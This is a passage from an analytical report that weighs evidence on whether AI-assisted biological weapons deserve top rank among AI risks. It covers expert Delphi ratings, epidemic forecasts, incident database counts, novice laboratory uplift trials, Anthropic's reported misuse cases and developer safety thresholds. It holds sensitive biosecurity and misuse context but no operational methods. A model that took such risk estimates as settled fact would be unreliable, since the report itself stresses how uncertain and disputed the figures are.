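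Each expert rated only the subdomains they said they knew about, out of the Repository's 24. For each subdomain, they divided 100 points among the study's five severity levels, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organizations add no new measures aimed at AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

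These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
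| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Weapons and cyberattacks tied for first place, but the five means are so close that their order matters little. The risks differ more in their estimated chance of catastrophe. The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks only 0.05 points above false information, but about 1.6 times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks is close to what an even split of the points would give, but an even split would also have put the mean at 3.00, so the experts weren't just spreading their points evenly.

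Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, one of the largest falls in the study. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell whether the experts considered this risk easier to reduce or just rated it higher to begin with. The researchers also described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict controls on the sale of synthetic DNA and another better network security.

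In a separate question, all the experts could choose up to three of the 24 risks as their top concerns. More experts chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) than any other risk, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). The share for weapons and cyberattacks is about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if every expert had picked three at random.

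The category may have ranked higher because it was broad. If the list had separated cyberattacks from weapons, the votes might have been split between them, and power centralization could have come first.

### Why 21% is not a figure for biology

The experts gave a single score to a category that covers malware, autonomous weapons and every kind of CBRN weapon, and their written comments suggest that many of them thought first of cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues published five comments on this category. Four are entirely about cyberattacks, and the fifth mentions biology once, in a list of things that specialized AI systems might enable. None gives a pandemic as the reason for a high score. Five comments can't show what all 84 experts were thinking, but the team picked them partly because they reflected views that several experts shared.

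The definition of catastrophe also makes it easier for cyberattacks to qualify. Besides a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, the experts could count intangible damage on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates how AI could change the risk of biological attacks, treats 12,000 expected deaths a year as equivalent to about $100 billion. At that rate, the threshold for deaths is over 80 times as high as the threshold for losses. A cyberattack that caused $100 billion in losses could therefore count as catastrophic while doing as much harm as an epidemic that killed 12,000 people, which the experts' scale for physical harm would rate one level lower.

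One panelist argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cause catastrophic losses every year, and gave the threshold as $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. Much of this crime presumably doesn't depend on AI, but an expert who added up losses over five years could consider a catastrophe almost certain without expecting anything new to happen.

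Another panelist, commenting on AI systems that work less well for some groups, asked whether experts should count all the harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. The same question matters for weapons, because without AI criminals would still attack computer networks and some states would still have biological weapons programs. The study's severity scale defines each level by the size of the harm and gives no baseline, so experts who agreed on the facts could still have given very different answers.

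Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say their categories may have hidden important distinctions, such as the one between a state's autonomous weapons program and one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. They kept the categories broad because the experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, then judge how vulnerable various groups and industries were and who was responsible for dealing with each risk. A longer list would probably have driven many of them away. They also tested the scale on six experts and raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage a year. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

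These are good reasons for the design, but it doesn't yield a rating for biology. Combining the scores for weapons and dangerous capabilities wouldn't help, because it would count scenarios that fall in both categories twice and still include a lot of material unrelated to biology.

### Who took part

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend three months answering questions about its dangers, and the team accepts that the panel may have been more concerned about AI than experts in general. The panel was 68% male, and 79% of its members came from Europe or North America.

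The panels for individual risks ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so comparing two risks partly means comparing two groups of people. If specialists tend to think their own subject is especially dangerous, all the scores may be too high, some more than others. The question about top concerns is a useful check because everyone saw the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks still came first.

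The interval of 15.1% to 27.5% shows only how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for these problems or for how far such experts might be from the truth. The experts also disagreed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophe, which the average doesn't show.

The probabilities seem too high in general. Even assuming mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. One of these risks is that AI systems are less accurate for some groups than for others. This can kill people, for example through bad medical decisions, but a 1 in 20 chance that it causes more than a million deaths or similar harm by 2030 seems very high.

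MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", and cites American guidance on dam safety in support. Engineers can inspect a dam and study how similar dams have failed, whereas Saeri and colleagues describe their own figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. A panel's belief that there is a 21% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to investigate the risk urgently, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk exceeds a threshold designed for measured hazards.

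### Engineered viruses in a survey of AI researchers

An earlier and much larger survey asked a question that comes closer to biology. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares answering "substantial" or "extreme":

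| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations | 73% |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% |

Engineered viruses are only an example in the third scenario, so a researcher who was thinking of drones or malware could have given the same answer. But engineered viruses are the only example in the summary of the results, and people often picture the example they are given. The item is therefore probably closer to biological misuse than the Delphi category is, though it covers other threats too.

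Grace and colleagues point out that people could be concerned about a scenario because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the results can't separate these reasons. The ranking therefore doesn't show that AI researchers thought deepfakes would do more harm than an engineered virus. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so many of the researchers may have considered them more likely.

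The order also differs from the one in the Delphi study, where weapons ranked above both false information and disinformation. This is weak evidence that opinion has changed, because the two studies asked different people different questions two years apart. The Delphi study's false information category covers only what AI systems spread inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns count as disinformation. A deepfake made to influence an election would therefore count toward the top scenario in the other survey but not toward false information in the Delphi study.

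Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and their expertise was in AI. They may have known better than biologists what language models would soon be able to do, but they had no special knowledge of how hard it is to start an epidemic.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in predicting political events to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They also asked how that probability would change if AI systems reached various levels of ability.

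The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory experiments. General forecasters gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

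The experts also expected safeguards to offset most of the added risk from more capable AI. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert expected the annual risk to rise to 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4%, nearly the original figure, if AI companies also prevented people from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

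Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If we take the experts' conditional forecast literally, the risk for 2028 should now be about 1.5%.

A later panel gave a much lower forecast. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). By then AI had already matched the virologists on the test, yet the median forecast for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The definition was slightly wider than before because it also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so an increase would have been less surprising than no change.

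Different people took part, which may explain some of this, but conditional forecasts are also hard to make well. Before an AI system passes a test, people may imagine that passing requires the skills of a working virologist, then decide afterward that the test measured something narrower. The fivefold increase in the earlier study is therefore better evidence that experts expected AI to matter than of how much the risk has risen.

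Parry and colleagues could also check some of their panel's predictions against a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site was running. Beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to complete all three main tasks, and 12% of the others. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

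Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, then overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Their forecasts of an epidemic are hard to correct because these known errors are in opposite directions.

When the forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered the second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 didn't change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, in which 25% of beginners with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did. The median forecast for an outbreak was then 0.7%. The panel thus treated the trial as relevant, but expected the risk of an epidemic to rise less than fivefold if five times as many beginners succeeded. People who can complete the tasks may still fail at a later stage, and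 most of them don't want to hurt anyone.

All these forecasts cover "human-caused" outbreaks, in which Parry and colleagues include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The probability of an outbreak from biological misuse alone must therefore be lower than the totals they report. Their panel also disagreed widely about the baseline, with a quarter of the forecasts at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high.

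*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only deliberate attacks by lone attackers, using a simple model that combines historical cases, expert judgments and base rates. If AI enabled another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase of 0.85 percentage points with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. That average is above the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe, though many individual epidemics could fall below it.

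The highest of the recent estimates comes from an online forecasting crowd. In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page was a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a major biological event before 2030, or about 1.7% a year. But the question includes outbreaks among animals and plants, so a disease that destroyed a major crop could count even if it infected no people.

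### From 0.3% a year to 21% in five years

The Delphi figure covers five years, while most of the epidemic forecasts cover one. Over five years, a risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 1.5%, and 1.5% a year adds up to about 7%. Both are still far below 21%, even though the epidemic studies use a lower death threshold (100,000 instead of a million).

The kind of average also matters. Saeri and colleagues report means, but the epidemic studies report medians, and a few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot without changing the median. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. If the Delphi answers on weapons and cyberattacks were equally skewed, the median would have been between 6% and 7%. That is only an illustration, but it shows that the choice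 of average could account for a large part of the gap.

Most of the rest probably comes from cyberattacks, other weapons and the easier-to-meet financial threshold. Nobody can calculate their exact shares, because different people answered the two sets of questions. The Delphi panel may also have been more worried about biology than the biologists were. But if the epidemic forecasts are roughly right, biology contributes only a small part of the 21%.

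Forecasts for a much stricter threshold are lower still. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments where a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths and estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They rightly say that the thresholds are too different for a direct comparison. They also say that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This is less reassuring, since estimates of 21% and 2.1% are within an order of magnitude of each other and could lead a government to very different policies.

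The most recent comparison is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, which asked AI experts and superforecasters about AI-related catastrophes that would kill more than 10% of the world's population. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. These estimates cover every way AI might cause such a catastrophe, not only weapons.

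The same survey also asked about much smaller events, in which AI caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If one happened, both groups saw a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these figures imply a chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031. The Delphi panel gave a higher probability to catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may be because the Delphi scale also counted intangible harms and didn't require a single event, but the gap still suggests that the Delphi panel was unusually pessimistic.

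Forecasters most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the expected causes of these smaller events, followed by military systems. They mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, along with transportation accidents. These answers are evidence of what forecasters think will happen first, not what they think would be worst, because an event that kills 50 people counts the same on this question as a pandemic that kills 50 million.

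### Where experts and superforecasters disagree

On epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, biology experts and general forecasters gave similar answers. They disagree much more about the worst outcomes. In 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which they exchanged arguments and made forecasts about threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the results for biology, which appear here with those from the later studies:

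| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | Similar |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
| Engineered pathogens kill over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogens cause human extinction, by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about how severe a catastrophe would be than about how likely one was. The experts' estimate for a catastrophe was about four times as high as the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was 100 times as high. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests roughly what share of catastrophes it expected to end in extinction, which was about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. These are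 ratios of medians, so they may not match what any particular person believed.

Extinction is a large part of the danger in the experts' figures, but in the superforecasters' figures nearly all the danger comes from disasters that humanity would survive. This difference matters for documents that rank engineered pandemics first because they might be irreversible.

Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters on only some questions. They predicted more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, but fewer with at least 100,000. A general tendency among biologists to exaggerate their field's dangers wouldn't explain this. Experts may think that most attackers will fail to cause a large outbreak, but that the most capable could do much worse than superforecasters expect.

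Some evidence suggests that superforecasters predict results in this field better than virologists and biosecurity experts do. In the study by Parry and colleagues, superforecasters expected 16% of beginners with AI to complete the laboratory tasks, virologists expected 40%, and biosecurity experts were in between. The actual figure was 5.2%. However, the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

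The 15 people who predicted the trial's results most accurately did not have a very different view of epidemics from the whole group. Before seeing the results, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. A trial that ends in a few months is also a poor test of whether someone can predict an event that might happen once in several centuries, and nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

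Some of the disagreement may come from the difficulty of expressing very small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. Superforecasters have more practice with such numbers than most biologists do. A biologist who says 1% may mean only that extinction is unlikely but possible, and a superforecaster with the same view might say 0.01%.

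## Whether the evidence supports putting biology first

A ranking of AI risks by recorded harm would put fraud near the top and biological misuse near the bottom. Experiments on how much AI helps would-be attackers give more reason to rank biology high, but they don't clearly justify putting it first, because there is much better evidence that criminals and spies already use AI for cyberattacks.

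The documents also differ in the evidence they require. A risk only has to appear in a published classification to enter the MIT AI Risk Repository. NIST's profile focuses on risks for which empirical evidence already exists. Catastrophe-focused overviews accept a plausible route to disaster, because a record of engineered pandemics would exist only after they had happened.

### Six incidents out of 988

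The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that caused or nearly caused harm. An older snapshot, which a computer program sorted into the MIT categories, covers 988 incidents:

| Subdomain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
| Unfair discrimination | 115 | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
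| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 84 | 9% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | about 6 | 0.6% |

The last row is an estimate, because the page gives figures only for the five largest subdomains. The page shows 283 incidents under malicious actors. Fraud and disinformation account for 277 of them, which leaves six for malware, drones and all CBRN weapons combined.

There is no published count of biology incidents, and the number could easily be zero. Including the "dangerous capabilities" subdomain would add at most eight incidents, because the other 253 of the 261 incidents in the AI safety domain are robustness failures. At most 14 incidents in the snapshot could therefore fall under either of the two subdomains that mention weapons.

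The collection has since grown to 1,600 incidents, and the "vast majority" of the malicious ones are still in the fraud subdomain, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

A few classification errors could substantially change such small counts. If the program misplaced one incident in every hundred, about ten of the 988 would be in the wrong subdomain, which is more than the total for weapons and cyberattacks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which the best of several AI models agreed with two human reviewers' joint verdicts about as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. But the test covered only ten incidents, so it can't show how often a model misses something as rare as a weapons case.

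Many incidents also never reach the database, because reporting is voluntary. Thompson notes in his slides for NIST, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, that most harm from AI goes unreported. Cyberattacks are probably among the most underreported, since victims may prefer to keep quiet and often can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

### Why quiet years reveal little

Even a complete record of past harms would be a poor guide to the risk of engineered pandemics. There has been no known AI-assisted epidemic in the four years since ChatGPT came out. The chance of four years without one would be 98.8% if the true risk were 0.3% a year, and still 94% if it were 1.5% a year. The absence of an epidemic so far is therefore only weak evidence for the lower estimate over one five times as high.

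If the risk were 1.5% a year, the world would have to go almost 200 years without an epidemic before the record became surprising by the usual 5% standard. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant for that long. The models of 2022 could do far less than those of 2026, so the earliest years without an epidemic are evidence about much weaker tools.

As Grey and Segerie point out, humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe, so no incident record could be long enough to assess the worst outcomes. But the same reasoning would make almost any imagined disaster impossible to disprove from experience. A writer who sets the incident record aside therefore needs other evidence that the danger is real.

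### Five cases from Anthropic

AI companies can see some activity that never becomes a public incident. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses and two involved toxins. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind.

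The research could also have had peaceful uses, such as vaccines or painkillers, and Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists meant harm. The company treats the cases as evidence that researchers with links to hostile states want to use its models for sensitive work, and says they don't show that an AI-assisted biological threat is imminent. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in such states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

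An incident database would probably miss all five cases because nobody was hurt. It is unsettled whether it should include them, and Thompson lists the definition of an AI "incident, hazard, or near-miss" among the open questions.

Anthropic's evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger than its evidence on biological misuse. One espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, and a criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. For conventional weapons, Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The company chose its most notable cases, so their number doesn't show how common each kind of misuse is. But the biological cases have no victims, unlike the cyberattacks, and no obvious purpose, unlike the rocket project.

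### Attention in US policy documents

Policymakers' attention is another possible sign of how seriously people take a risk. AGORA, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, is a collection of AI laws, bills and other governance documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how MIT researchers compared more than 1,000 of these documents with several classifications, including the Repository's 24 subdomains.

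The MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary lists the five subdomains that the most documents cover, led by security vulnerabilities in AI systems, and the five that the fewest cover. Weapons and cyberattacks are in neither list, so they rank somewhere between sixth and nineteenth. The summary doesn't give their exact share or separate biology from the rest.

Coverage doesn't closely follow experts' views of severity. Power centralization is among the five least-covered subdomains, although the Delphi panel put it fourth by mean severity. The MIT team suggests that coverage may depend on how long policymakers have discussed a topic and how well it fits existing legal concepts. Privacy law, for example, long predates language models, so it is easy to extend to them.

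These rankings are rough. An AI model rated the documents and tended to overstate how well they covered risks. Most of the documents are US government proposals, and a bill that never passed counts as much as a law.

### Early studies of planning

NIST's reassuring 2024 text relied on experiments in which people made plans on paper. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some people in each group GPT-4 as well as internet access. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

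RAND's study had 36 participants and compared two language models with the internet alone. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than those made without AI, and plans made with the other slightly higher, but again the differences weren't significant. RAND's participants used ordinary versions of the models, which refused some requests, while OpenAI provided a research version with fewer restrictions. The RAND study therefore tested the safeguards as well as the models' knowledge.

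Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. More recently, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The AI models often did better alone than novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

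### A trial in a real laboratory

Making a weapon takes practical work as well as answers to questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners with practical work in biology, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. This was the Active Site trial whose results surprised most forecasters.

The team randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. Seventy-seven could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that modeled the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone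 was in.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, so the difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

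The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells (69% against 55%), but it narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and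 users.

### What the trial can't show

The first limit is the age of the evidence. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to reflections by one of its researchers published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026). Preparing the trial had taken four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. He recommends running such trials about twice a year, because a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

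Participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use the tools. But a real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain materials, while the trial provided a working laboratory and left out the problem of obtaining materials. The trial may therefore have made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, while also making AI less useful.

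It also provides little evidence about skilled attackers. A trained biologist can often recognize when a model is wrong and think of the right follow-up question, which novices often can't do. Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning tasks, according to its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet 0.37, a significant difference, though even the best plans had flaws. Like the early OpenAI study, this test measured plans, not laboratory work. METR calls for pilot studies with experts but warns that they will be much harder to run, partly because success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

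### Bad advice from older models

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio offered a partial explanation for the trial's result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on one core task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer.

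The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as getting past those choices. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped most of the others. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could work. The success rate in the practical part of the task may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% that the original count implied (12 of 56).

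Mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials had used a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as a measure of what novices could do with the models of late 2026, which only a repeat of the trial could measure.

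### Where developers draw their thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before such a trial is finished. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections meant to keep the model from helping with CBRN weapons. It called this a precaution, prompted by the model's better test results.

Anthropic now uses a lower threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), but doubted that tests for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

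These decisions about safeguards don't include an estimate of how likely an attack is. Anthropic says its older models clearly couldn't give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of today's models. A company that adds protections when it can no longer rule out a danger will sometimes add them when the danger is small. It also judges its own products, and has a commercial reason to keep restrictions light and a reputational reason to look careful.

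The two thresholds also correspond to different parts of the argument for putting engineered pandemics first. Help with known weapons mainly affects how many people could attack, while help with new ones could also make the worst attack more severe. The November judgment is therefore somewhat reassuring about severity, but less so about likelihood.

Tests are also moving toward research skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three exploratory tests that OpenAI reported for its latest models. Two are OpenAI's own. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, and the other tests whether it can invent new computational methods. The third, from Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory procedure a model can carry out alone. High scores would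 be more relevant to how much AI could help experts than to how much it could help beginners.

AI models' abilities in biology are still uneven. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that models answered biology questions better than before but still had trouble with a complete DNA design task.

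### The dispute over the burden of proof

Skeptics think the level of concern exceeds the evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded that the available science did not support popular fears about AI and biology. They found uncertainty in both the theories of how AI might increase the risk and the experiments meant to test them, and called for more rigorous work as AI improved.

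That was a fair reading for the models of 2024. It is less accurate now for tests of knowledge and planning, where AI gives large and statistically significant help. The main evidence on laboratory work is still a trial that found no significant difference. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article whose title means "The day AI creates biological weapons", reports that quite a few scientists consider current measures sufficient.

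The dispute now centers on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people normally learn by doing. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

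The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Inexperience was a barrier for most people over eight weeks, though Rodriguez and colleagues show that some of what looked like poor technique was bad advice, which better models can fix.

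Skeptics also want evidence of danger before governments and companies restrict useful research. METR's account makes the precautionary case well: safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show danger will be late. This is a strong argument for building safeguards early but a weaker one for ranking biology first, since companies could say the same about preparing for cyberattacks or loss of control.

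### Results that would change the order

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be especially useful. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how various results would change their estimates. If half of the AI group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would be 1.3%, a little more than four times the 0.3% estimate if only 5% did. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected success with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% by 2030.

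The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime for 2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an exchange rate between deaths and dollars that makes those losses equivalent to about 2,500 deaths. If an epidemic would kill 1.4 million people on average, as that report implies, then by this rough calculation AI would have to raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.18 percentage points to do as much expected harm as those crimes.

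The forecasters' estimates fall on both sides of that line. The forecasters would add about 0.4 points for a trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and a full point for one in which half did, but almost nothing for a repeat of the 2025 result. The comparison is crude, because much cyber-enabled crime doesn't involve AI and the FBI's figure leaves out most of the world. But it shows why people who agree about severity can still disagree about which risk should come first.

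The same finding would affect each kind of document differently:

| Finding | MIT AI Risk Repository | NIST's profile | Catastrophe-focused overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI greatly helps novices in a laboratory | Little change until new classifications add entries | Stronger text, same alphabetical place | Up, because more people could attack |
| AI helps experts make worse pathogens | Little change | Stronger text on design tools | Up, for both likelihood and severity |
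| Well-trained users with current models gain nothing | No change | The cautious text stays | Down, but mainly for novice attackers |
| New defenses reliably stop outbreaks | No change | Possibly more suggested actions | Down, because fewer attacks become pandemics |
| Someone uses AI in a small biological attack | Perhaps a few entries from lists of incidents | Direct evidence of harm | Up, because the intent is no longer hypothetical |

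Expert ratings like those in the Delphi study would respond clearly to all five findings only if the panel rated biology separately.
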